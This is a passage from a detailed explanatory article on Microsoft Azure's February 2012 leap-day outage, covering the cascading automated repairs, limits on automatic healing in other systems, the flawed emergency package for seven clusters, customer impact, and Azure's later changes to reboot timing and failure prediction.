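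Waiting causes a much shorter delay when the repairs work. If re-created machines normally report in after ten minutes, the Fabric Controller can then start on the next server. A failed rack of 20 servers would still take more than three hours to clear, a long time for customers with machines on the last few. Healing several servers at a time would shorten the delay but let a cascade spread faster.

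### Present-day limits

Kubernetes is a widely used open-source system that runs applications on clusters of servers, which it calls nodes. If a node stops responding, Kubernetes waits five minutes by default and then evicts its applications, so that they can run elsewhere. Kubernetes' *Nodes*, a page of the official documentation, gives these default limits on eviction:

- Normally, Kubernetes evicts applications from at most one node every ten seconds.
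- If at least 55% of the nodes in a zone are unhealthy at the same time, it slows to one node every 100 seconds. A zone is a part of the cloud provider's infrastructure meant to fail separately from the others.
- If the cluster has 50 nodes or fewer, it stops evicting instead of slowing down.
- If every node in every zone is unhealthy, it evicts nothing.

Kubernetes' *kube-controller-manager*, the reference page for version 1.36, adds that at least three nodes must be unhealthy before the 55% rule can apply.

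These numbers would have done little to stop the cascade in the worked example. At one node every ten seconds, clearing the 64 servers in the third round would take less than 11 minutes, a short delay compared with the 75 minutes between rounds. The slower rate would begin only when 550 of the 1,000 servers had failed, and evictions would then continue at 36 an hour.

The Kubernetes limits are meant for a different false alarm. If the network between the controller and the nodes breaks, many healthy nodes seem to fail together, and moving their applications would be pointless. Kubernetes therefore stops moving applications when every node appears to be down. It also detects failed nodes mainly by their own heartbeats. On leap day the host agents were still running, so a rule based on their heartbeats alone would not have marked the servers as broken.

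Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a closer equivalent to the HI threshold in EKS, its managed version of Kubernetes. According to AWS's *Automatically repair nodes in EKS clusters*, automatic repair of a standard managed group stops by default when more than 20% of the nodes are unhealthy, though repairs already in progress continue. The rule applies only to groups of more than five nodes, since a single failure in a group of four would be 25%. Customers can choose another percentage or an absolute number, and can separately limit the number of simultaneous repairs. One of AWS's sample configurations sets a 10% threshold and allows at most three repairs at a time.

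A percentage threshold that works for a small group of servers can allow too many failures in a large one. In the example cluster, 10% is 100 servers and 20% is 200. The cascade has taken out 73 servers after the third round and 585 after the fourth, so without a cap on simultaneous repairs, either threshold would stop it only after the fourth round.

Large services still run some automatic repairs without an adequate limit. During the AWS outage of October 2025, newly started machines entered service before their network settings had reached them. Health checks on Amazon's network load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, then failed even where the equipment was sound, and automatic failover took working capacity out of service. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* records that engineers restored the healthy capacity by switching off the failover 2 hours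 and 44 minutes after monitoring detected the problem. AWS then announced a "velocity control mechanism" to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove in such a failover.

### Counting failed repairs

All these limits depend on the number of unhealthy servers or restrict the pace of repairs. Guo and colleagues propose also using the history of each failure. If the repair software records how it identified a failure, it can detect that its own repairs are causing new failures, and stop. Doing nothing does not fix the fault, but it leaves people working servers and spare capacity while they look for the cause. Guo and colleagues do not recommend doing nothing in general, and they acknowledge that software in a large system may never have enough information to determine whether a repair is doing more harm than good.

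On leap day, the Fabric Controller needed only a short history to connect each new failure with an earlier repair. It had that information because it had chosen the new server for every virtual machine it re-created. In the worked example, all eight re-created machines from the first server fail at 6:30 PM. One failure might be a coincidence, but eight out of eight is strong evidence that moving the machines does not help. A rule that stopped healing at that point would limit the loss to nine servers. A failed rack would not trigger the rule, because its machines start normally elsewhere.

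Cluster API, a Kubernetes project for creating and replacing the machines in a cluster, has a limit of this kind for the machines that run the cluster's control software. Cluster API's *Configure a MachineHealthCheck* explains that the software counts a retry when the replacement for an unhealthy machine also fails, and that an operator can set a maximum number of retries. By default there is no maximum. The software also treats a failure more than an hour after the last repair as a new and unrelated problem, unless the operator changes that period. With Azure's three timeouts, a re-created machine took 75 minutes to register as a failure, so a one-hour window would have treated every leap-day failure as unrelated to the repair before it.

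## What did the engineers do after the alarm, and what did customers lose?

The alarms at 5:15 PM on 28 February alerted Microsoft's operations staff, who notified the developers on call for the Fabric Controller. The post-mortem gives these times for the main repair, but seven clusters needed a different fix.

| Time (PST) | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 5:15 PM | The first clusters reach the HI threshold and alarms go off | – |
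| 6:38 PM | Developers identify the bug | 1 h 23 min |
| 6:55 PM | Microsoft disables service management worldwide | 17 min |
| About 10:00 PM | Engineers finish a plan for testing and releasing a fix | 3 h 5 min |
| 11:20 PM | The corrected guest agent is ready | 1 h 20 min |
| 1:50 AM, 29 February | The fix passes its tests in a test cluster | 2 h 30 min |
| 2:11 AM | One production cluster is finished, and release to all clusters begins | 21 min |
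| 5:23 AM | Microsoft announces that service management is back in most clusters | 3 h 12 min |

In Microsoft's first statement, Laing wrote that operations staff became aware of the problem at 5:45 PM, half an hour after the alarms. Laing may have taken that time from Azure's public status dashboard, because Sechrist's log in *Microsoft Azure Global Outage Continues* gives the same time for the dashboard's first message.

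### Where twelve hours went

The repair took 12 hours and 8 minutes from the alarm to the announcement. SentinelOne counts from the first failure at 4:00 PM and describes the repair as "thirteen hours for what sounds like a one-line fix."

Finding the bug took 83 minutes, about a ninth of the time from the alarm to the release of the fix. The engineers had corrected code 4 hours and 42 minutes later. Microsoft says they finished a plan at about 10:00 PM but does not otherwise explain how they spent that time, and the date check itself is unlikely to have taken long to write. Testing and releasing the fix took another six hours. SentinelOne advises other companies to practise building, testing and releasing a small change before an emergency, and to write down the steps for a junior engineer who may have to follow them at 3:00 AM.

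Microsoft released this fix in stages. While the test cluster was running, engineers also tried the corrected guest agent on virtual machines that ran some of Microsoft's own applications in production clusters. They then updated one full production cluster before the rest. That update took 21 minutes, although an ordinary update of the agents took many hours. Microsoft does not explain the difference. Perhaps the engineers could leave running virtual machines alone because those already had valid certificates.

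Even without a fix, the date error would have gone away at 4:00 PM on 29 February, when 1 March began in UTC. For most clusters, the repair therefore restored service management about ten and a half hours sooner than waiting would have. Waiting also had a drawback, because clusters that had reached the HI threshold were not replacing failed machines. But the seven clusters that Microsoft disconnected at 2:47 AM would have stayed connected. The final all-clear came at 2:15 AM on 1 March, more than ten hours after leap day had ended in UTC, so Microsoft spent the last part of the outage only repairing earlier damage.

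### Switching off service management

Seventeen minutes after identifying the bug, Microsoft disabled service management in every cluster for the first time, to stop customers from damaging their own running applications. A customer who noticed a missing virtual machine might well have tried to add another or launch the application again, which would have started a new chain of failures.

Microsoft had to shut off the functions worldwide because every cluster ran the faulty guest agent, including clusters that had raised no alarm. It restored the functions in each cluster as it installed the fix there, so most customers were without them for up to ten and a half hours.

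Microsoft reports that most applications that were already running kept going, but their owners could not change them. An online shop, for example, could not add machines for a busy evening or fix a bug in its own program. Pallmann (2012), in *On the Recent Windows Azure Leap Day Outage*, writes that the shut-off also made emergency deployments impossible and interfered with moving to another datacentre, a standard way of recovering from a cloud failure. Pallmann held Microsoft's MVP award for outside experts and described himself as a fan of the platform.

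Until the fix arrived, though, an emergency deployment would have failed in any datacentre, because it needed new virtual machines. In those hours the shut-off blocked little that would have worked, except operations that create no new machine. According to Microsoft's list of when the guest agent needs a new certificate, customers could safely have stopped an application, removed some of its machines or updated its program in place. Microsoft could have had much the same protection by blocking only launches, the addition of machines and operating-system updates.

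Microsoft later promised controls that would let it disable some functions and leave others "up and visible." This suggests that on leap day its engineers could only disable all functions or none.

### Which services failed

The outage affected Azure's Compute service, which ran customers' virtual machines, and several services that depended on it. Microsoft lists Access Control, which handled sign-in for applications; Service Bus, which passed messages between them; the web portal for SQL Azure, Microsoft's online database; and Data Sync, which synchronized databases. Azure Storage and the SQL Azure databases themselves kept working, and Pallmann understood that no customer had lost data.

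During the day, the dashboard also listed the Azure Marketplace and, in parts of Europe, SQL Azure Reporting, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Outages Hit Windows Azure; Microsoft Blames Leap Year* (2012). An application could fail even if its own virtual machines were healthy. If it used Access Control, for example, its users could not sign in while that service was down.

### What the 3.8% counted

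At 9:00 PM on 28 February, Microsoft announced on the dashboard that the fault had affected fewer than 3.8% of hosted services, its term for the applications customers had deployed. Engineers installed the incompatible package in the seven clusters almost six hours later, so the figure covers only the early damage from the date error. It was already out of date when news reports repeated it the next day.

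Microsoft later posted much higher figures for three regions, which Sechrist lists as 37% of hosted services in North Europe, 28% in South Central US and 6.7% in North Central US. Sechrist dates this second problem to about 2:30 UTC, hours too early. Eurasia Review's *Microsoft's Azure Cloud Infrastructure Suffers Serious Outage* puts the first dashboard message about it at 10:55 GMT (2:55 AM in Seattle), eight minutes after the update to the seven clusters.

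The early figure seems to be a share of all hosted services, while the later ones are shares of each region. Microsoft did not publish how many applications each region held, so the regional figures can't be combined exactly. If Azure's six regions had all been the same size and the other three had been unaffected, the regional figures would average about 12% worldwide, three times the early figure.

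Microsoft did not explain what it counted as affected either. In *Microsoft Azure outage lessons*, Hilgendorf (2012), an analyst at the research firm Gartner, reported speaking to several customers who suspected that the 3.8% left them out. Hilgendorf also heard from customers whose virtual machines were online but too slow to use. Most cloud contracts covered only a service's availability, not its speed, so Hilgendorf warned that providers might not report such cases.

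Customers also disputed Microsoft's statement on the dashboard that "Deployed applications will continue to run." CRN's *Microsoft Azure Cloud Service Hit With Worldwide Outage* quotes a customer whose company took payments around the clock in Britain and Europe. Its websites stopped responding at about 11:00 AM GMT, minutes after the update to the seven clusters. Microsoft's statement may have been literally true, since a virtual machine can keep running without a network connection, but nobody could reach its applications.

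The British government's new CloudStore, a website where public bodies could buy online services, ran on Azure and went down as well. Rossi reports in *Azure outage triggered by leap day, Microsoft thinks* that it was offline at 12:20 PM GMT and working again by 5:40 PM. Another customer, quoted by Datamation, feared losing two potential clients who were trying out its system that day.

Other applications in the same regions were barely affected. The developer rogerjenn (2013), who published monthly uptime reports, ran a demonstration site on two virtual machines in South Central US. It was down for only 35 minutes in all of February 2012 and 20 minutes in March. Pallmann and his customers did not get their applications back until 5:00 or 6:00 PM on 29 February.

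### Eight hours or thirty-six

Published figures for the length of the outage differ by a factor of more than four, mainly because they measure different things:

- **About 8 hours.** Voice of the DBA (2012), a database blog, counts only the loss of service management and considers most customers' virtual machines unaffected.
- **About 9 hours.** Channel Futures' *Leap Year Bug Causes Massive Microsoft Windows Azure Outage* (2012) counts from 5:45 PM to 2:57 AM, when, according to Laing's first statement, most customers had service again.
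- **About 13 hours.** SentinelOne counts from the first failure to the announcement at 5:23 AM. Starting from the alarm instead gives about 12.
- **Up to 23 hours.** Rossi counts from 5:45 PM to the time of Laing's statement the next afternoon, when some customers were still without service.
- **34 hours.** iTnews' *Microsoft issues Azure credits for leap day outage* uses the full span. From the first failure at 4:00 PM on 28 February to the all-clear at 2:15 AM on 1 March was 34 hours and 15 minutes.
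- **Almost 36 hours.** Vaughan-Nichols (2012), in *Microsoft's Azure cloud leap-day meltdown*, gives this as the time that service management was down. Even the whole outage was shorter by Microsoft's times, and most clusters had service management back on the first morning.

The nine-hour figure ends at 2:57 AM, when Laing said most customers had recovered. By then, the seven clusters had been cut off from the network for ten minutes. Most customers could still have recovered, because most had no machines in those clusters.

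The 34-hour figure best measures how long Azure had a problem, but it greatly overstates the disruption most customers experienced. Applications in the seven clusters that came back at 5:30 PM had been unreachable for nearly 15 hours, and many other applications never stopped running.

Later statistics on cloud reliability have the same weakness. Li, Liang and colleagues (2013), in *The Cloud's Cloudy Moment*, collected press reports of 112 cloud outages and added up the longest time each could have affected a customer. Their total for Azure in 2012 is "more than 26.5 hours". The leap-day outage alone lasted longer than that from first failure to all-clear, and the storage failure in December lasted more than two days.

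### The dashboard and the phone lines

The dashboard was Microsoft's main way of telling customers about an outage, but many could not open it. Hilgendorf, who got it to load on only 25 to 30% of attempts, blamed its dependence on the failing cloud service and argued that providers should host such pages independently.

Microsoft already ran its service dashboard both on Azure and on the separate systems behind Microsoft.com, with copies in several places. According to Microsoft, the dashboard failed intermittently because traffic was exceptionally heavy and the system was switching visitors between those copies. A second host was therefore not enough, because the page also had to handle a large share of Azure's customers checking it at once.

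Those who did get through had trouble finding out what was happening. The dashboard listed more than 60 services region by region, without a summary. Schwartz (2012) writes in *Microsoft Promises Better Communication After Azure Leap Day Outage* that hourly updates failed to appear. Microsoft says it posted them every hour but admits that they were often generic or repeated earlier ones. Sechrist's log supports Microsoft's account of the first evening, though Hilgendorf noticed large gaps early in the outage. One customer quoted by CRN had watched the page all day and complained of "a complete lack of estimates" of when service would return.

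Many customers phoned instead, and waited longer than usual for an answer. Microsoft attributed some of the extra calls to the faulty dashboard and the lack of news elsewhere. It promised a summary view and more detailed updates, and said it would use its blog, Facebook, Twitter and email more. It also began to review how many support staff it needed.

The dashboard failed again during a storage outage in December 2012. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Explains Dec Azure Outage* (2013) reports that customers could get no details for an hour and a half because the page depended on the storage unit that had broken down. Another large outage disrupted the dashboard in November 2014. By then Microsoft had other channels, and staff posted updates on Twitter and other social media instead, according to a company message reproduced by OnMSFT.

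### A third off the bill

Microsoft gave a 33% credit to every customer of Compute, Access Control, Service Bus and Caching (which kept frequently used data in fast memory), whether or not the outage had affected them. The credit covered the whole billing month, and customers did not have to file a claim.

The full 34 hours come to about 5% of a 29-day month, so the credit was generous, at nearly seven times a proportional refund for the lost time. But it could be very small compared with a customer's losses. For example, a shop that paid Microsoft $1,000 a month and earned $500 an hour (both invented figures) would have lost $7,500 in sales over 15 hours offline and got $330 back. Pallmann called such reimbursements "nothing compared to the business revenue you may have lost," and Schwartz also thought credits rarely cover the cost of downtime.

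Pallmann and Hilgendorf both concluded that customers had to protect themselves against outages. Pallmann advised planning for the loss of a full business day, since even a provider that keeps its uptime promises may be down for six to eight hours a year. Hilgendorf recommended running important applications in more than one region, but warned that this could cost up to ten times the advertised price.

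Nobody could start a new copy of an application until service management returned, cluster by cluster, in the early hours of 29 February. Until then, a second region would have helped only customers who already had a copy running there. Afterward, customers could launch new copies in the repaired clusters, while some applications in the seven clusters stayed down until the evening. A copy already running in Western Europe or Asia would probably still have been useful, because the dashboard messages about lost traffic listed only North Europe and the two American regions.

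## Why did the fix for seven clusters cut off every machine in them?

When Microsoft switched off service management at 6:55 PM on 28 February, most clusters had received all or nearly all of the new release. Seven had only just started the update, so most of their servers still ran the old host and guest agents while some ran the new ones. This mixture made the repair harder, because a guest agent needs a host agent of a compatible version. It had not caused the failures, since both versions of the guest agent contained the date error.

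### Going back to the old release

Everywhere else, the engineers kept the new release and corrected its guest agent. In the seven clusters, they went back to the old Fabric Controller and host agent and added a corrected guest agent. Microsoft doesn't give a reason for this choice.

The host agent worked with a networking plugin that set up each virtual machine's network. Without a working plugin, a virtual machine could run but could not send or receive anything. The engineers built their package around the old host agent and overlooked that the package contained the plugin written for the new agent, which was incompatible with the old one.

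| Servers in the seven clusters | Host agent | Networking plugin | Guest agent for new machines | Result on leap day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most servers before the repair | Old | Old | Old, with the date error | Running machines work, new ones fail to start |
| The other servers before the repair | New | New | New, with the date error | Running machines work, new ones fail to start |
| All servers, as the engineers intended | Old | Old | Old, corrected | All machines work |
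| All servers after the update | Old | New | Old, corrected | Machines start but have no network |

Most of the servers already had the old host agent and a matching plugin. As far as Microsoft's account shows, the package reinstalled the host agent version they already had and replaced a working plugin with the wrong one. Only the servers with the new agents needed to be rolled back, and the rest needed just the corrected guest agent. Perhaps the engineers wanted every server in a cluster in the same known state, which would have made the cluster easier to manage afterward.

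### A test that missed the network

The engineers first tried the old host agent on a single server that had already received the new one. The virtual machines on it started and seemed healthy, but they could not reach the network. Nobody checked for this, so the engineers missed the failure that the fix would soon cause for customers.

Microsoft doesn't list the signs of health it checked. The platform's usual sign was the heartbeat, which passes between two programs on the same physical server. A virtual machine can probably keep sending it after losing contact with everything outside that server. The Fabric Controller would then count the machine as working, even though a customer's website on it would be unreachable.

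The package broke networking on every server that received it, yet the test server passed. A single request from another computer to a web page on that server would have exposed the fault. Testing a hundred servers the same way would not have helped, because they would all have passed too.

The staged trials of the main fix included virtual machines running Microsoft's own applications. Even if no engineer had tested the network there, users would probably have noticed that the applications were unreachable.

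### Seven clusters at once

The engineers "felt confident enough with the tests" to skip the update domains, which would have added many hours to the work. At 2:47 AM they updated all seven clusters with what Microsoft calls a blast update, which changes every server in a cluster at once. Every virtual machine there lost its network connection, including those that had run without trouble since before leap day.

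Each cluster had about 1,000 servers, so the update put roughly 7,000 servers at risk at once. Trying it in one cluster first would have put only about 1,000 at risk.

Such a trial would probably have needed a pause of only ten or fifteen minutes after the first cluster. Microsoft's test had missed the problem, but the company noticed it quickly once real customers were affected. Eight minutes after the update, it warned on its dashboard that "Incoming traffic may not go through for a subset of hosted services" (quoted in Data Center Knowledge's *Windows Azure Cloud Hit By Downtime*).

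The update domains would have slowed the damage but might not have prevented it. The Fabric Controller would have waited at most 15 minutes for the machines in one domain to report healthy before moving to the next, so the update, if left running, would have cut off every machine over many hours. An application with copies in all five default domains would have lost about a fifth of them at first, and operators would have had time to notice the missing traffic and stop the update.

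The HI threshold did not protect these clusters either, because it limited only the automation. Microsoft mentions no similar limit on what operators could do to a cluster, or to several clusters at once.

### Failures outside the seven clusters

It was the middle of the night in Seattle but 10:47 AM in Britain and Ireland. Tech Monitor (2012) reported that, for British users, Azure had trouble in the early hours, seemed to have been fixed, and went down again late in the morning. The operators of the British government's CloudStore said on Twitter that Azure had suffered a "power outage." Microsoft got their site working again that afternoon by moving it to a "different Azure install", presumably a healthy cluster.

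Access Control and Service Bus ran in the seven clusters, so applications elsewhere that relied on them also failed. Redmond Magazine's *Outages Hit Microsoft's Azure Cloud Platform* (2012) adds that some American customers could not log in to the Azure Marketplace or sign in through OAuth, a standard way for one website to confirm a user's identity to another.

The number of servers understates the damage, because applications elsewhere depended on Access Control and Service Bus. Microsoft later said it was reviewing its recovery process so that services of this kind would come back first. A trial on a cluster that ran neither service would have kept a bad package from harming those applications.

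### The repair of the repair

The engineers built a corrected package and began testing it at 3:40 AM, 53 minutes after the failed update. This time they checked the virtual machines' network access and other aspects of their health. They started another blast update at 5:40 AM, and Microsoft says the seven clusters were "largely operational" by 8:00 AM.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, describe this episode as "another three-hour outage." About three hours passed between the failed update and the start of its repair, but according to Microsoft's timeline, it took more than five hours to get most of the clusters working.

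Even that may be too short. Redmond Magazine, which followed the dashboard through the day, reported that Microsoft was still "actively recovering" applications in the three affected regions at 11:30 AM. By about midday Microsoft had recovered more than half of the applications, but a large share still had problems four hours after the clusters were supposedly working. Recovery was still under way at 2:30 PM.

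The two accounts may describe different things. A cluster can be largely operational while many applications in it still lack a machine. If 5% of the servers remain broken and an application has ten copies, each on a different server, the chance that at least one copy is missing is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This can't be the whole explanation, because an application with nine of its ten copies would have been running all day, but Pallmann and his customers were not back up until the early evening.

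Some servers were in corrupted states, which Microsoft blames on "the various transitions." A server that had received the new agents before leap day went through three software changes: to the new release, back to the old host agent with the wrong plugin, and then to the corrected package. Developers and operations staff restored and checked the damaged servers by hand for the rest of the day. Microsoft gave the all-clear at 2:15 AM on 1 March.

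By then nearly 23 and a half hours had passed since the failed update, more than two thirds of the 34-hour outage. In his first statement, Laing had mentioned only the leap-year error, and Microsoft did not explain the incompatible package until its post-mortem.

### Haste, fatigue and a second package

Microsoft attributes the mistake to "our eagerness to get the fix deployed" and to its confidence in the test. Sillito and Kutomi (2020) found similar haste at other companies in *Failures and Fixes*, a study of 30 software incidents, half examined through interviews with eight engineers and half through published reports. They observed that changes made during an incident can make it worse, and that engineers often do little testing of them because they are in a hurry. The sample leans toward memorable failures, so it can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that Azure's engineers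 were not unusually careless.

SentinelOne suspects exhaustion as well, saying the team "was probably running on caffeine and fumes" by the time of the failed update, nine and a half hours after the first alarms. This is an outsider's guess, and Microsoft doesn't mention fatigue or say whether a fresh shift had taken over.

Research makes the guess plausible. In an experiment with novice developers, *Need for Sleep* (2018) found that those who had missed a night's sleep wrote code about 50% more likely to miss its requirements. Eyolfson, Tan and Lam found in *Do Time of Day and Developer Experience Affect Commit Bugginess?* that changes submitted between midnight and 4:00 AM tended to have more bugs. But Microsoft's engineers were not novices, and programmers who work at 3:00 AM may differ from others in ways besides tiredness.

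The work done later that night is also evidence against fatigue as the main cause. Microsoft finished the successful trial of the main fix at 2:11 AM and was testing a working replacement for the bad package at 3:40 AM, when anyone who had been there since the alarms would have been even more tired.

SentinelOne also argues that the package was unnecessary. Most clusters already ran the new release, and the seven had started to receive it. Microsoft could have finished updating them and used the same corrected guest agent everywhere, instead of building and testing a separate fix for the old release. The corrected agent had worked in a full production cluster by 2:11 AM, 36 minutes before the engineers sent the package to the seven clusters. SentinelOne allows that something missing from Microsoft's account may have prevented this.

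There is a reasonable case for going back, though, because finishing the update would have meant installing a whole new release on most of 7,000 servers in the middle of an emergency. Engineers also learn to undo a recent change when something breaks. In three of the fifteen incidents that Sillito and Kutomi collected from interviews, engineers resolved the problem by rolling back to an earlier version.

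All three of those incidents had begun with a deployment, so the earlier version was free of the problem. On leap day, the old guest agent had the same date error as the new one, so rolling back still required newly built software. The engineers took on the risk of a new package without the usual benefit of a rollback, which is returning to software that already works.

Mismatched versions are a common cause of failed upgrades. Zhang and colleagues examined 123 upgrade failures in eight widely used systems that run across many machines, such as the database Cassandra. About two thirds came from an incompatibility between two versions of the software, and 63% were discovered only after release. Ordinary tests run only one version at a time. More than 80% of the failures would have appeared if developers had run two consecutive versions together.

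The missing network check is the best-supported explanation because Azure's engineers ran the incompatible parts together on a real server, where they failed as they later would everywhere else. Haste, fatigue and the choice of release may each have made a bad package more likely, but checking the server's network connection would still have revealed the fault. An automatic check during the build might have caught it earlier by rejecting any package whose plugin did not match its host agent.

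### When speed was worth the risk

In an emergency, staged deployment delays the fix for every customer outside the trial. Zhang and colleagues note that companies often don't have time for a careful trial on a few machines when an upgrade is urgent. Azure did have time to try its main fix on a full cluster, which its engineers updated in 21 minutes, finishing at 2:11 AM.

We can roughly estimate how much downtime the same trial would have caused in the seven clusters, measured in cluster-hours. One cluster-hour means that every machine in one cluster is down for an hour. Microsoft did not publish what share of the clusters' virtual machines were down before 2:47 AM, so this estimate assumes 4%.

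- **If the package is good**, a trial in one cluster delays the repair of the other six by 21 minutes, or 0.35 hours. The cost is 6 × 0.35 × 0.04, or about 0.08 cluster-hours.
- **If the package is bad**, a trial saves the healthy 96% of the machines in those six clusters from an outage that in fact lasted at least 5.2 hours. The saving is 6 × 5.2 × 0.96, or about 30 cluster-hours.

On these figures, the trial is worth running if the chance of a bad package is more than about 1 in 360. This assumes the trial would expose the fault, which seems likely given how soon Microsoft noticed the lost traffic.

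The calculation leaves out service management, which customers in the seven clusters also wanted back. If losing it was as bad for them as losing their applications, which is surely an exaggeration, the delay would be equivalent to losing 6 × 0.35, or 2.1, cluster-hours. The trial would then be worthwhile if the chance of a bad package was above 7%. Even that chance seems plausible for a package that engineers had put together overnight from two releases and tried on one server.

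By 5:40 AM, all the machines in the seven clusters were already disconnected. If the package was good, a trial would again have added about 2.1 cluster-hours of downtime, since six clusters would have stayed offline for another 21 minutes. If the package was bad, a trial would have prevented very little downtime, because the six clusters would have stayed offline until a better package was ready, whether or not they had received the bad one.

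A blast update was therefore a defensible choice at 5:40 AM, and it worked. The main risk was that a bad package might do lasting damage beyond the lost connection. The corrupted servers showed that this was possible, but the engineers had reduced the risk with a better test.

The "blast" update also saved less time than its name suggests. Two hours passed between the start of the test at 3:40 AM and the start of the update, and Microsoft doesn't explain how it used them. If the package was ready for a first cluster within the first hour and a half, a 21-minute trial there would not have delayed the rest.

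On 22 February 2013, security certificates for Azure's storage service expired, and customers everywhere lost access to their data over HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's standard protocol. This time, Microsoft chose to test its fix properly before applying it. In its account, Microsoft writes that an earlier outage had taught it to do this to prevent "secondary outages." It doesn't name the earlier outage, but the description fits leap day well.

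Engineers had found the cause by 1:15 PM and spent until 6:22 PM developing and testing a way to replace the certificates on each server. The tests turned up several problems, which they corrected. At 7:20 PM they began applying the fix to the US West datacentre. They waited until service had returned there at 8:50 PM before releasing it to the rest of the world, and they finished at 10:45 PM.

The trial made HTTPS customers in every other region wait about an hour and a half longer. But customers using unencrypted HTTP could still reach their data, and some had switched to it to get around the fault. As in the seven clusters before 2:47 AM, some service was still working, and a bad fix released everywhere at once could have taken it down.

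## How has Azure changed the way it retries, escalates and deploys?

Azure now calculates how long to wait before rebooting a server, uses experiments to choose among several repairs, and runs diagnostic checks before it acts. Microsoft also audits its code for leap-year errors. Most of the evidence comes from Microsoft engineers, who publish percentages but rarely the underlying numbers.

Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th 2012* (2012), the post-mortem of 9 March, ends with a list of planned improvements. Microsoft describes many of them with the phrase "we are taking steps" and gives no deadlines, so outsiders can only look for later evidence that it made them. Five address the engineering faults that let the outage spread or prolonged it.

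| Promise in March 2012 | Did Microsoft keep it? |
|---|---|
| Test for date errors and search the code for them | Yes, as far as its later audits and two later leap days can show |
| Tell software faults from hardware faults, and isolate them before they spread | Partly. Azure now diagnoses before it repairs, mostly one server at a time |
| Fail fast, instead of waiting 75 minutes to report an error | Partly. Repairs are faster, but some decisions still took up to 26 minutes in 2025 |
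| Switch off some management functions and leave others running | Unclear. Azure can close single servers to new virtual machines |
| Restore shared services such as Access Control first | Unclear |

### Three more leap days

Microsoft had reviewed its code for similar mistakes by the time of the post-mortem. It also promised better code-analysis tools, but these seem to have taken longer. In Microsoft's February 2016 warning to developers, the writer knew of no tool that could point out leap-year bugs and thought text searches "can only get you so far."

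By early 2020 Microsoft was scanning new code as its teams wrote it. Microsoft (2020) also reports that its engineers had audited all of Azure's services, along with the libraries and operating systems those services used, and had built on work from the 2016 leap year.

The 2016 warning appeared four weeks before leap day, so it describes Microsoft's preparations but not how Azure performed on the day. Code of Matt's *List of 2020 Leap Day Bugs* (2020) and *List of 2024 Leap Day Bugs* (2024) collect public reports of failures worldwide on the next two leap days, and neither includes an Azure outage.

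Johnson-Pint, who compiled both lists, had helped prepare Microsoft for leap day 2020, so the lists are not fully independent of the company. The 2020 list also leaves out bugs that people fixed in advance. But the lists include errors as small as a wrong rainfall average in a weather app, so he is very unlikely to have missed an outage on the scale of 2012. The worst failure of a Microsoft product in the 2024 list is minor. OneDrive's feature for showing old photos from the same date reportedly got stuck on 28 February.

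Other software still has the same kind of bug as the guest agent. In 2024, a tool in Phoenix, a framework for building websites, tried to create certificates that expired on 29 February 2025, a date that does not exist. New customers of Teller, a financial software company, could not download a certificate they needed because the code that generated it had a leap-year bug.

### How long to wait before a reboot

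In 2018, the Fabric Controller assigned each server one of 22 states, which still included Human Investigate, according to Pandey and colleagues. The controller marked a server "Unhealthy" after failing to reach it for more than a minute. It then waited ten minutes for the server to recover before rebooting it, and used the same wait everywhere in Azure "due to historical reasons."

Rebooting a server takes down every virtual machine on it, even though the server might have recovered by itself a minute later. But if the server was never going to recover by itself, waiting before the reboot only prolongs the outage.

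Pandey and colleagues looked for the wait that makes the average downtime as short as possible. Call the wait τ and the time a reboot takes C. Let f(t) be the probability density of recovering without help at time t, and S(τ) the probability that a server is still down after a wait of τ. The average downtime is then:

D(τ) = ∫₀^τ t f(t) dt + S(τ) × (τ + C)

The integral covers servers that recover by themselves, and the other term covers those that need a reboot. Differentiating gives D′(τ) = S(τ) − C f(τ), which is zero when:

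f(τ) ÷ S(τ) = 1 ÷ C

The left side is the hazard rate, the rate at which servers that are still down recover by themselves. If a reboot takes 15 minutes, the controller should keep waiting while more than about one in 15 of the remaining servers recovers each minute, and reboot once the rate drops below that. The rule works because the rate usually falls with time. A server that has been unresponsive for half an hour is much less likely to return in the next minute than one that has just stopped responding.

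To get an actual number of minutes, Pandey and colleagues needed a formula for the recovery times. One that they used is the Lomax distribution, which allows for a few very long delays. It has two parameters, κ and λ:

- The chance of still being down at time t is S(t) = (1 + λt)^(−κ).
- The hazard rate is λκ ÷ (1 + λt).
- Setting the hazard rate equal to 1/C gives τ = κC − 1/λ.

The paper prints the last result as C/κ − 1/λ, which does not follow from its own equations and must be a slip.

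If κ is 0.8, C is 15 minutes and 1/λ is 2 minutes (all invented figures), the best wait is 0.8 × 15 − 2 = 10 minutes, which happens to be the wait Azure already used. The table compares it with other waits.

| Wait before rebooting | Servers that recover without a reboot | Average downtime |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 15.0 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 63% | 8.4 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 76% | 7.9 minutes |
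| 20 minutes | 85% | 8.4 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 94% | 10.8 minutes |

Halving or doubling the best wait adds only about half a minute. Pandey and colleagues found a similarly flat curve in their data and suggested using the leeway to keep any single server from staying down too long. The reboot time matters more. If a reboot took less than two and a half minutes in this example, the formula would give a negative wait, so the controller should reboot at once.

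In practice, C is an average, because a reboot sometimes fails. Suppose 90% of reboots work and take 10 minutes. In the other 10%, the controller gives up after 20 minutes, puts the server in Human Investigate and takes another 40 minutes to get its virtual machines running elsewhere. C is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 15 minutes. Microsoft's software did this calculation for all possible paths between states, using records from the previous 30 days.

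Pandey and colleagues estimated that replacing the fixed ten-minute wait would cut total downtime by 10%. This was difficult to check because, once a server is rebooted after a shorter wait, nobody can tell whether it would have recovered a minute later. They therefore had the Fabric Controller randomly use the new wait in 35% of cases and the old one in the rest, and compared the two groups. The deployed version reduced customers' downtime by 3% for unresponsive servers. New limits on how long to wait for a restarting server reduced downtime by 4 to 5% in those cases.

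The formula treats each server separately. It does not account for how many other servers stopped in the same hour, although that would be the best clue to a fault with a shared cause. The 30-day averages would not have helped on leap day either, because they would have come from ordinary days.

### Human Investigate becomes one option among several

Microsoft next tried to act before servers failed. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues) describes Narya, a system that began running in Azure in June 2019. Narya uses signs such as disk errors to predict which servers are about to fail, then chooses what to do about each one.

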